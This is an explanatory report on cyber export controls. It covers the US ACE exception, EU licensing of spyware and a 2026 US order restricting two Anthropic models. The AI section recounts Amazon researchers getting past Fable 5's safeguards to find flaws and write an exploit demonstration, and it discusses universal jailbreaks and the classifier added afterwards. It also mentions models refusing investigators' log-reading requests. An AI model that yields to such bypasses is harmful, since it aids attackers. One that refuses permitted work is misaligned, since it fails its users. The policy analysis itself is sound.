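1. Do the entries cover the item? Published software and technology fall outside the regulations, and intrusion software itself is not on the list. Technology shared for vulnerability disclosure or incident response is exempt. In all these cases the exporter does not need ACE.
2. Is the item going to a country in group E:1 or E:2, or to one of its nationals? If so, ACE is not available.
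3. Is the recipient part of the government of a country in any of the five D groups, or acting on its behalf? If so, ACE is not available even for incident response, apart from two narrow exceptions. If the recipient belongs to the government of a country outside groups D and E, only the last question remains.
4. Is the recipient a private party in a D:1 or D:5 country? If not, only the last question remains. If so, ACE still covers tools and knowledge related to intrusion software when the recipient is a favoured type of organisation, meaning a subsidiary of a US company, a bank or other financial firm, an insurer, or a civilian medical institution.
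5. If a private recipient in a D:1 or D:5 country is not a favoured type, is the purpose vulnerability disclosure or incident response? If so, ACE covers the export. It also covers deemed exports, so the purpose does not matter when an American shows controlled technology to a colleague from one of these countries inside the United States, unless the colleague is acting for that country's government.
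6. Does the exporter know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item to affect information or computer systems without the authorisation of their owner, operator or administrator? If so, ACE is not available, whatever the answers to the earlier questions.

An exporter who cannot use ACE may still be able to send the item under another licence exception. If none applies, the exporter can apply for a licence.

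The two exceptions for governments apply to countries in both group D and group A:6, whose members receive better treatment. In 2021 the countries in both groups were Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan. Their national response teams can receive controlled items to deal with an incident, fix a flaw or support an investigation. Their police and courts can receive only "digital artifacts", meaning traces found on a computer system, and only to investigate or prosecute an incident that affected a favoured organisation. The 2021 version mistakenly allowed exporters to send these traces to anyone in the three countries, and any controlled item to the police. The bureau corrected this in May 2022.

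### How officials read the new terms

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (February 2022) answer 34 questions about the rule and settle several disputes from 2015 in researchers' favour. A researcher can privately send a foreign software maker both an exploit and the explanation behind it, even if neither side will ever publish them. In 2015, officials had offered this freedom only for information that both sides expected to become public. Companies also do not have to give the government their zero-day exploits to obtain a licence, whereas the 2015 draft would have let officials demand the relevant source code.

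The answers also make it easier to separate intrusion software from the tools that control it. Some payloads act as both, hiding on one machine and delivering further malware to others. The bureau treats such a program as intrusion software, which leaves it uncontrolled. This helps responders, who often can't tell what a captured file does until they or a colleague have analysed it. On its face, however, the same reading would make a self-spreading payload easier to export than a testing program that launches one.

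The bureau's broad list of people responsible for remediation includes system administrators, bug bounty organisers, response teams, product developers and companies' blue teams. Training can also qualify if its purpose is to fix flaws or practise responding to incidents. To decide, the bureau looks at who is receiving the training and why, what the trainer is passing on, and what the trainees will do with it.

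In one of its examples, an American responder plans to use controlled software and technology to train the security staff of a corporate partner in a D:1 country. ACE covers the partner's staff. The partner then invites a few local officials, who may bring technical consultants. Both groups count as government recipients, so the responder needs a licence before releasing controlled items in front of them.

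Many common security tools do not need ACE. The bureau says that the entries do not cover port scanners, network traffic recorders, vulnerability scanners that do not exploit what they find, or testing tools that were not designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools. Most of the remaining commercial testing products probably contain encryption, and a product with working encryption usually stays under older US encryption controls, which have their own licence exception. In May 2022 the bureau added ACE's ban on unauthorised use to that exception, so that nobody could avoid the ban by adding encryption to an intrusion tool.

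### The European Union's version

The EU copies the Wassenaar list into Annex I of its dual-use regulation, so the exemptions for disclosure and incident response apply there through the same technology entries. The current annex, the European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items* (2025), appeared on 14 November 2025, took effect the next day, and is directly binding in every member state. It follows the December 2024 Wassenaar list, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025).

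ACE exists only in US law, so a European exporter who wants to send a controlled tool outside the EU has to use the EU's general authorisations or apply to a national authority for a licence.

The United Kingdom's separate list, the *UK Export Control List* (2025), defines incident response more broadly, to cover exchanging necessary information "or software". The definition appears beside terms for chemical weapons and deactivated firearms, so it seems to belong to the controls on military goods rather than the dual-use entries. It shows that governments could exempt tools as well as knowledge.

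### One incident under the Wassenaar and US rules

Suppose the freight company from the earlier example is American. Its responder learns that the same intruders have broken into a privately owned haulage firm in a country that is in group D:1 but not A:6. She wants to send the firm's security team three things: the captured payload, a written explanation of how the exploit works, and an unpublished testing program that can launch the exploit against a copy of a server. The program was designed to deliver intrusion software and contains no encryption. She also wants to send all three to the country's national response team, a government agency that coordinates repairs.

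The table assumes that neither recipient is under sanctions and that she has no reason to expect misuse.

| Item | Wassenaar list alone | US rules: private firm | US rules: government agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captured payload | Not controlled | Free | Free |
| Explanation of the exploit | Exempt if the recipient needs it to deal with the incident | Free on the same condition | Free on the same condition |
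| Testing program | Controlled | No licence if it is for responding to the incident | Licence required |

The controls don't cover the payload in any case, because it is intrusion software, which the members never controlled. The practical reason given in the British slides is that every sample is different, and that if samples were controlled, taking any infected laptop across a border could be an export violation. If the responder had also recovered the program the attackers used to direct their payloads, that program could fall under 4.D.4, and she would then have to treat it like the testing tool. An exploit developed for military operations could fall under US arms-export law, which takes precedence over these rules.

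She can send the explanation to the government agency without a licence, though this is hard to see from the rule. The restrictions on government recipients in section 740.22 apply even to incident response, and the bureau states in one of its answers that such exports require a licence. But both the restrictions and the answer concern controlled items, and the exemption in 4.E.1 takes the explanation off the control list, so she doesn't need ACE. The bureau confirmed in 2021 that this exemption applies "regardless of the type of end user". It still depends on the agency's role. The exemption would not cover an intelligence service that wanted the explanation to build its own exploit, because the service would not be repairing anything.

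The testing program is the hardest of the three. For the private haulage firm, ACE depends on her purpose. The definition of incident response mentions only exchanging information, so read literally it might not cover a program at all. The bureau reads it more broadly and says ACE allows exports of 4.D.4 software for incident response, but warns that improving a customer's general security is not enough in a D:1 country. Her case is strong if the firm will use the program to check whether its servers are open to the exploit the intruders used, and much weaker if it just wants a good testing product.

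She also has to know who owns the firm. Since May 2022, the definition of a government recipient has included haulage firms, ports, airlines and utilities in which a government holds at least 25% of the voting shares. If the state held a quarter of the firm's voting shares, sending the program would require a licence. If the victim were a hospital, she would not need to show that the program was for incident response. This appears to apply even to a public hospital, because the definition of a government recipient excludes the favoured types of organisation.

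Whether she needs a licence also depends on how she delivers the help. According to the bureau, running a testing program from a server in the United States is not an export, even when the client is abroad. She could test the agency's servers remotely without a licence, though she would need one to send the agency the program. She could also avoid needing a licence by taking the program abroad on her laptop under the tools-of-trade exception, if she met its conditions, or by using an open-source testing framework. A well-advised responder could use any of these options, but a small security team in the middle of an incident may not know about them.

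### Complaints that remained

The law firm DLA Piper acknowledged in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) that ACE could cover most countries, but argued that it depends so much on the facts of each case that it would be useful only for a narrow set of exports. That seems too harsh, because for a private recipient outside groups D:1, D:5 and E, ACE requires only that the exporter have no reason to expect misuse. The criticism is fairer for group D countries, where an exporter may have to find out about the recipient's shareholders, clients and plans.

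Several commenters on the 2021 rule also called it complicated. Some were confused by its double negatives, since it listed restrictions on an exception and then exceptions to those restrictions. The bureau rearranged the section in response, but introduced an error that was still there in August 2026. The opening paragraph refers readers to paragraph (c)(4) for the ban on unauthorised use, which is now in (c)(5).

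Another comment called the bureau's cost figure a gross underestimate. The bureau had estimated that the rule would lead to 170 new licence applications a year and cost exporters $2,520 in total, and it replied that nobody had supplied data to support the criticism or offered another figure. Its estimate assumed about half an hour for each application at $30 an hour, which leaves out the time a company spends working out whether it needs a licence. The number of applications is also uncertain, because the bureau counted 120 of them from shipments in 2020 under broad categories that also include ordinary computer and telecommunications products, and derived the other 50 from general trade figures. Even if the true number were several times higher, it would be far below what companies had predicted in 2015.

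The bureau refused to change the rule on people who act for governments. One company warned that it would have to check whether independent researchers and bug hunters had government ties before talking to them, which would discourage cooperation across borders. According to the Federal Register, the bureau agreed that exporters would sometimes have to make such checks, but considered them necessary to stop governments in group D from obtaining controlled items through intermediaries. The exemption in 4.E.1 reduces this problem, because a company does not need ACE to discuss a flaw with someone who is helping to fix it. The checks matter more when the company wants to share a tool, or knowledge that goes beyond the repair.

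Commenters also criticised the definitions as too narrow. Researchers often share exploit techniques to understand a class of attack or prevent future attacks, without a particular flaw to fix or incident to deal with. Commenters asked the bureau to cover preventive work and to drop the requirement that information be "necessary". The bureau declined, saying that much of what worried them was never controlled, such as descriptions of attackers' methods and warnings that a product has a flaw. Detailed instructions for building an exploit are controlled. Under ACE, an American researcher can send them to a private colleague in Germany who only wants to study the technique. Sending them to a private colleague in China for the same purpose requires a licence, unless the colleague works for a favoured organisation or the researcher intends to publish the work.

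## Did the amended controls spare defenders and restrain spyware sellers?

The damage that security companies forecast in 2015 does not seem to have happened, probably in part because officials never applied the old text to ordinary research. The controls have done much less to restrain the trade in surveillance tools. In the best-documented cases, the product was on the control list and a European government licensed the export anyway.

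### What happened to defenders

Bauer, Brockmann and colleagues wrote in *The export control regimes*, published in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that experts in vulnerability disclosure had "broadly welcomed" the 2017 wording. Their only source for this is an article by Katie Moussouris, who had helped negotiate the change, so the claim rests on one well-informed opinion rather than a survey of the industry.

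European licence figures are a harder test of whether the controls spare defenders, because the EU has applied the intrusion-software entries since 2014 and has no counterpart to the broad American exception. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), national authorities received 18 applications to export intrusion software in 2024. Even if defenders filed all 18, the burden across Europe was tiny compared with the at least 1,000 licences that Symantec alone had expected to need under the American draft of 2015.

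The count is incomplete, though. One application can cover several products and destinations, and some governments report little. Sweden withholds most of its figures, and only 14 of the 27 member states supplied data for 2022 and 2023, according to Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026).

A low number in 2024 also doesn't show that the 2017 exemptions helped, because European researchers had kept reporting flaws under the original text. Better evidence would be a fall in defenders' applications after 2017, or companies resuming work that their lawyers had stopped.

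The industry's silence is some evidence that the amended controls spared defenders. The companies that led the protest in 2015 had lawyers, lobbyists and allies in Congress, and they would probably have complained again if they had needed thousands of licences. The 2021 American rule drew far fewer comments than the 2015 draft.

But a lack of reported harm is weak evidence that the controls did no small harms. A researcher who decides not to report a flaw because a lawyer had doubts won't file an application or show up in any statistics. EU governments recorded 270 breaches of dual-use export rules in 2024 and imposed 144 penalties, but the European Commission does not break these down by product, so we can't tell how many, if any, involved security researchers.

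### What governments licensed

Italy's treatment of Hacking Team shows how much the effect of the controls depended on the officials who applied them. Italy first allowed the company to export under a general licence. In 2016, the year after the company's files were leaked, Italy withdrew that licence and required it to seek approval for individual sales outside the EU, although the controls' definition of its product had not changed.

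EU governments rarely refuse exports of "cyber-surveillance items", a category that includes intrusion software and equipment for intercepting calls. In 2024 they approved 293 and refused 13, about 4% of decisions. In 2023 they approved 330 and refused 20. They were stricter with these products than with other dual-use goods, for which they reported 487 refusals and 18,549 individual licences in 2024. Sellers may not apply for sales they expect officials to block, so a low refusal rate does not prove that governments are lenient.

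It is hard to learn more from the official figures. The Commission publishes approvals and refusals only as totals for all cyber-surveillance items, so the 13 refusals could include most of the applications for intrusion software or none of them. It also lists products and destinations separately, so readers can't tell which products went where. The Commission told Human Rights Watch that so few companies export these items that fuller data might identify them.

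Human Rights Watch sent freedom-of-information requests to all 27 EU governments. Seven supplied their data, while France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain were among those that refused or did not answer. Bulgaria's data show that it authorised exports of intrusion software, interception systems or both to Azerbaijan in 2022. Poland licensed exports of interception systems to Rwanda in 2023, although the Rwandan authorities had used the phone spyware Pegasus against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017. The Polish ministry replied that it had examined the risk of human-rights abuse and found none.

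More detailed evidence came a month later from leaked Bulgarian export licences for Circles, a surveillance company whose owner also bought NSO Group, the Israeli maker of Pegasus. Human Rights Watch's *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (2026) reports that between 2018 and 2023 Bulgaria licensed the company's exports to 15 countries, including Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Morocco and the United Arab Emirates. The customers included intelligence services, police forces and private companies. Human Rights Watch checked the files' metadata and matched their export codes to codes the ministry had released. The licences don't show whether Circles shipped anything.

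Bulgaria's economy minister said the ministry had "zero tolerance for abuses". The foreign ministry told Politico that the company's paperwork listed the purposes as fighting crime and terrorism and finding missing people, according to The Next Web's *Leaked licences show Bulgaria greenlit surveillance exports to governments accused of repression*. A police force that intends to track journalists would list the same purposes, so officials could have learned more from the customer's record than from the paperwork.

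### Why the sales went on

Sales to abusive governments could have continued because the definitions missed some products, because officials approved sales of products the definitions covered, or because sellers moved to more permissive countries. Some evidence supports each explanation.

The clearest gap in the definitions concerns the Swedish company MSAB, which makes devices that bypass a phone's passcode and copy its contents. Swedish officials told Human Rights Watch that these devices may escape the EU's controls because MSAB did not "specially design" them for covert surveillance. That phrase helps keep ordinary security products out of the intrusion-software entries, but it may also exclude a tool that police can use against dissidents as well as thieves. Commercial trade data show exports of the devices to India every year from 2023, though Human Rights Watch found no specific evidence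 that Indian authorities had misused them. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that EU governments recorded no applications for forensic or investigative tools in 2024.

The Next Web points out that many systems are also hard to classify as either telecommunications equipment or intrusion tools, because they mix software, phone tracking and ordinary commercial hardware. Most of the Circles products seem to belong with telecommunications equipment. They included false phone masts that capture nearby calls, and software that probably exploits weaknesses in the network that links the world's phone companies. None of these products has to break into the target's phone, so the definition of intrusion software would not cover most of them. Circles still needed licences because other entries on the list covered them.

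In the Bulgarian and Polish cases, the definitions covered the companies' products, and officials approved the exports. These cases also suggest that the 2017 exemptions did not let spyware sellers avoid the controls, because these companies had licences, which they would not have needed if they were relying on an exemption.

Moving is the hardest explanation to test, because companies seldom announce that they have left a country to avoid its export officials. Circles began in Cyprus and is now in Bulgaria, but Human Rights Watch does not say why it moved. Both countries are in the EU and use the same control list, so the same products were controlled after the move, but different officials made the decisions. A seller with affiliates in several countries may not have to move at all. Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*, notes that spyware companies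 spread their corporate structures across countries such as Italy, Luxembourg and Ireland.

The Wassenaar rules did not bind NSO Group's home country, Israel, which never joined the arrangement. Ruohonen and Kimppa point this out and note that even members cannot veto each other's exports. Israel licenses spyware exports under its own law. Security researchers have found strong signs that Azerbaijan was a customer for NSO's Pegasus spyware, including servers that point to the country and infected phones belonging to Armenian journalists and activists. This evidence can't show whether Israeli officials approved the sale.

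### Restrictions on users and conduct

From 2021, governments added measures that depend less on what a tool can do. That November, the US Commerce Department put the Israeli spyware companies NSO Group and Candiru on its export blacklist. Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) reported that anyone sending them American goods, software or technology would need a licence, and that officials would start from a "presumption of denial".

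Unlike an ordinary export control, the listing restricts what a spyware company can buy, not what it can sell. Officials don't have to define spyware, and a researcher who has no dealings with the two companies can ignore the listing. But it applies only to companies that officials have already identified, and only to items under American jurisdiction. The leaked Bulgarian licences include exports to NSO Group in Israel, though Human Rights Watch does not say whether Bulgaria granted them before or after the American listing.

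In 2024 the United States went further and sanctioned Tal Dilian, who co-founded Circles and founded the spyware company Intellexa. In February 2026 an Athens court convicted him over the use of Intellexa's spyware against Greek journalists, politicians and business people. He has said he is appealing. Such a prosecution doesn't require a technical definition of a dangerous product, but it comes after the victims have been spied on.

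The EU's 2021 regulation kept the Wassenaar entries and added a test of how the buyer may use the product. Officials must consider a common EU policy of refusing an export if there is a "clear risk" that the recipient will use it for internal repression. A catch-all clause also requires a licence for unlisted surveillance products if the buyer may intend to use them for repression or serious violations of human rights. The clause still depends partly on capability, because it covers only products specially designed for the covert surveillance of people.

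Human Rights Watch objects that the clause relies heavily on exporters to look for and report risks, which is against their commercial interest. The Commission's guidelines of October 2024 list warning signs that exporters should look for, but do not oblige them to look for them. The regulation called for an evaluation to begin in September 2026, and the Commission said it might start as early as May.

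The Pall Mall Process (2025), a diplomatic effort that Britain and France launched in 2024, relies on promises. Its code of practice for states asks governments to license intrusion tools only for a specific user and a defined lawful purpose, and to discourage irresponsible sellers from relocating. Reflecting the complaints of 2015, it also says that governments should not use the controls to "hinder legitimate cybersecurity activity" and should make clear when penetration testing, bug bounties and similar work are legitimate.

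The code needs those safeguards because its subject is so broad. The trade body techUK (2025) lists vulnerability research, exploit development and command and control among the activities that the process covers. Although the diplomats wanted to regulate conduct, they still began with a list of capabilities, which includes much of what defenders do.

Twenty-seven countries have signed the code. On 11 November 2026, the process also produced guidelines for companies to vet customers, monitor use, and stop sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse. *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026) reports that 14 of the 43 countries at the conference, including the United States, endorsed the guidelines. Companies that ignore them face no penalties.

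### Are the newer measures better, or only newer?

The EU regulation has been tested the longest, and its early results are discouraging. It took effect in September 2021, so officials already had a duty to consider human rights when Bulgaria authorised an export to Azerbaijan in 2022 and Poland licensed one to Rwanda in 2023. Poland's reply suggests that officials can do the assessment the law requires and still approve the sale. They may have refused other, worse exports, or the regulation may have discouraged some sellers from applying. The published totals can't rule out either possibility, but they show no sign of a stricter policy, since refusals fell from 20 to 13 between 2023 and 2024.

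So far, even less evidence supports the Pall Mall code. A Ukrainian study found little evidence that any signatory had changed how it handles intrusion tools, according to the Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026*. One year is a short time to change procurement and licensing, so this does not yet prove that the code has failed. But Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a research institute, told Starks (2026), in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*, that there was no clear and coherent way to track what countries were doing. Without one, any success may be hard for a later study to detect.

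Israel and India, where important sellers are based, do not take part in the process. Some critics think it could do harm. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, told Panagiotopoulos that the process had moved governments from denying that they use spyware to embracing it. Alexandra Paulus of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs was more hopeful because drafting the code had started new debates inside governments. But she doubted that states that consider these tools important to their security would accept any mechanism for holding them to account.

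The American blacklist is at least binding, and it seems to have hurt the companies on it. Critics warned in 2026 that companies such as NSO Group might use the Pall Mall Process to repair their reputations and soften the effect of sanctions, which suggests that the sanctions had done some damage. Diplomats answered that the process would not consult companies under sanctions. This evidence is indirect, and it does not show whether fewer people were spied on. About 100 countries have bought commercial intrusion tools, according to a British intelligence estimate that Panagiotopoulos cites, so other sellers have many potential customers.

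### The definition or the decision?

The record supports blaming the licensing decision more than the technical definition, but not by as much as the number of documented cases suggests, because sales that officials approved are much easier to find than sales they never saw. A company selling something that no control-list entry covers has no reason to apply for a licence, so neither a leak from a licensing office nor a freedom-of-information request will reveal the sale. Human Rights Watch had to use commercial trade data to find MSAB's exports.

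Most of the known licences also concern interception systems, which accounted for 233 of the 320 applications in the EU in 2024. The licences are therefore better evidence of how officials treat surveillance exports in general than of how well the intrusion-software entries work.

Even so, the approved sales support what the Hacking Team leak had suggested, that a good definition does not restrain spyware sellers if officials will not refuse licences. Azerbaijan's record was public when Bulgaria authorised the exports. The wording mattered more to defenders, because they needed to know they were allowed to send an exploit analysis abroad before they sent it, and could not rely on an official's good judgement afterwards.

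## What happened when restrictions were put on a whole AI model?

The Wassenaar members spent years arguing over which hacking tools to control. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department avoided that question by restricting two entire AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Its order covered everything the models could do, from editing spreadsheets to writing exploits, and Anthropic responded by switching both off worldwide.

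### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 was open to everyone, while Mythos 5, the same model with lighter safeguards, went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on voluntary vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before their release, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

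On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House that people could get round Fable's safeguards. Amazon researchers had made the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, and a person familiar with Amazon's discussions said it was responding to the administration's request for feedback. Officials then spent 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to Cai and Haslett's Politico report, *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (2026).

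The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access either model inside or outside the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had 90 minutes to comply. The Commerce Department also threatened criminal charges in the letter, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut out Americans as well. Its other models stayed available.

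Two weeks of daily talks followed. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic described the organisations as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. The department lifted the whole order on 30 June, and Fable's users regained access the next day.

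### A private letter instead of a published rule

The order was an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department has often sent such letters to stop American firms from selling chips or chip-making equipment to specific Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says these letters are often a first step towards public restrictions, and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

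A published control applies to every exporter of a given kind of item, and companies can challenge its wording, as they did in 2015. By contrast, the public could not read this letter until Bloomberg published it four days later. The letter applied only to Anthropic, so OpenAI could keep selling similar tools for finding and fixing flaws.

The government's internal procedure was also shorter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve a letter that creates the need for a licence. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone. S&P Global (2026)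 reported that when a Republican asked about the bureau's priorities, Kessler said he did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security".

The letter cited two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The second power fits the order badly, because concern about Chinese military intelligence could justify requiring a licence for exports to China, but the order applied equally to a hospital's security team in France.

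A more basic problem is that typing a question into Fable may not involve an export at all. The user receives an answer, but the model stays on the provider's computers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau treated this kind of remote software use as a service outside its rules. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters doubted the bureau already had that power.

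The order's treatment of foreigners inside the United States depended on the deemed-export rule, which covers only a "release" of technology or source code. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department could argue that access to a model amounts to a release because a rival can ask the model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. But the rule does not cover compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the compiled version. The essay argues that if this possibility does not count as a release, distillation probably should not either.

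Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. The department lifted the order a week later, so the courts may never need to decide whether it had. The uncertainty matters to security companies because many sell tools that run online. If access to a model is an export, access to an online vulnerability scanner might be one too.

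### The case for the order and the case against it

Officials worried that if American researchers could get past Fable's safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. They were also reportedly worried about Chinese access to Mythos, which might explain why the order included a model available only to selected partners. Kessler denied that Jassy's call had caused the order. He said the order was based on the government's own assessment of the risk, and that this kind of work belonged to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing body.

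The other complaint was about the company's conduct. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the warnings. How a company responds to warnings doesn't change what its model can do, but it could matter to an official deciding whether to trust that company to repair a faulty safeguard, since the alternative to an order was to leave the repair to Anthropic.

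Anthropic replied that the report showed nothing dangerous. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws that Fable had found. Every model it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the Amazon researchers had reached behaviour within the safety margin, but not the harmful capabilities that the margin guards.

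This is the foreign-availability argument from the Wassenaar debate. Anthropic had an interest in the result, but others who knew the evidence agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, who had helped renegotiate the Wassenaar controls, read the report at Anthropic's request and called the order misguided in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published on the site of her company, Luta Security. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook who had spoken to technical staff involved, said the findings did not seem unique to Anthropic's models.

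However, the comparison does not fully address the officials' concern. It shows that this bypass gave its users little they could not get elsewhere, but another bypass might reach the abilities that set Fable apart. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking skills, but that it expected somebody to find one eventually. A government that thinks a universal jailbreak would be catastrophic might reasonably want to act before someone finds one.

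That argument would justify restricting every leading model, since none has perfect safeguards. *On Fable and Export Controls* is a statement from AI Village, a group that has run public attacks on AI safeguards at the DEF CON hacking conference. It accepts that determined attackers can defeat safeguards and concludes that no government could consistently demand perfect ones. Anthropic did not object to government power over releases as such, but it wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts, and it thought the order did not meet that standard.

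The order looks much broader than the public evidence justifies. The officials may have known more than they disclosed. But they lifted the order after Anthropic added a classifier aimed at the reported behaviour, which suggests they had not found the model too dangerous to release.

### What did defenders lose during the 18 days?

Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signers, including the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and a former AI officer of the National Security Agency, said the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Most signers had not seen the Amazon report, and Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read it.

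The most specific loss on record was at the US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and also protects government networks. Parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The order may not have been the only cause, because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February. Axios reported that the shutdown had "stunted" allies' cyber capabilities, but gave no example. AI Village pointed to open-source developers, many of them not American, who use AI to repair flaws before attackers exploit them.

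None of this shows how many flaws stayed open longer or whether any investigation stalled. Losing Fable probably did limited damage to security teams. They had had access to it for only three days, and its safeguards were already sending much of their work to a weaker model, as Rob T. Lee had found with routine incident response. The open letter itself included a joke about how little defensive work Fable would do. Mythos 5 was the greater loss because its partners could use it for the work Fable blocked.

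The critics' best argument against the order is that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could do everything in the report. But if that is true, defenders could have switched to either model for that kind of help, which weakens the critics' claim that the order harmed them. The two claims are compatible only if Mythos 5 was better at other, harder security work, as Anthropic says it was. In that case, the order did harm defenders, but officials also had more reason to worry about who could use the model.

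For some defenders, the interruption lasted longer than 18 days. When the order ended on 30 June, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations and was still coordinating with the government over the other Glasswing partners, including the international ones. The licence requirement had gone, but Anthropic had just lost its two newest models overnight and had good reason to stay well within what the government had allowed.

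Other effects are harder to trace to the order. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners whose names it had shared with the government, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported. OpenAI called this a short-term step at the government's request. Stamos feared a lasting effect, that American companies might stop building models that can do defensive research if that ability could get a model recalled.

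### The classifier that ended the dispute

To settle the matter, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier with the government's help. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, and Fable then passes the blocked request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but did not say how many more.

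By Anthropic's account, it accepted more false positives to block something that many weaker models would do anyway. An attacker whose request Fable blocked could send it to Kimi K2.7 instead. A defender could too, but only if she noticed the fallback and her employer allowed her to send its code to a Chinese company. Blocking this one behaviour therefore probably improved security only slightly. Anthropic mainly gained permission to sell the model again, which also mattered a great deal to users because they would otherwise have had no access to Fable.

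Moussouris had predicted in June that any repair would make the model worse for defence. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argued that it had, because debugging is much of defenders' daily work and most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. She compared the episode with the first Wassenaar text and with the American encryption controls of the 1990s, which led companies to ship weak encryption that attackers then broke. The encryption comparison is overstated, because those controls left products easier to attack, whereas a blocked Fable user gets an answer from Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same flaws.

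Fable returned with its new classifier on 1 July, and less than two weeks later Hugging Face's investigators found that leading models would not read their logs. Five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) mentioned both events in a letter and suggested that American laboratories might be "overcorrecting" under government pressure. That is possible, but nobody has shown that the new classifier blocked the investigators' requests. Fable's safety margin was already unusually wide when it launched, and the investigators reportedly had trouble with Claude Opus as well.

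Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and warn it quickly about serious jailbreaks. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for jailbreaks. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The first criterion would make foreign availability part of the decision. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon finding would score very low on that criterion, and a government using the scale would have had little reason to recall the model.

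### What Washington did afterwards

The administration kept the power it had used. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary route in the June executive order. That route is not entirely voluntary, because a company that declines it risks a letter like the one Anthropic received.

The five senators, all Democrats, wrote to the administration on 3 August. They accepted that officials might have been responding to a real danger, but objected that nobody could predict the next restriction. They asked which legal powers the government would use, how a company could present evidence or appeal, and how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability. They also asked how the government would avoid cutting off allies, critical infrastructure and foreign employees who posed no threat. The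 U.S. Senate letter asked for answers within 30 days and called for a law.

By October, Anthropic was circulating its own bill in Congress. Under the leaked draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The June order would have been very hard to justify under that test, at least on the public evidence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

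### Controlling a model's weights

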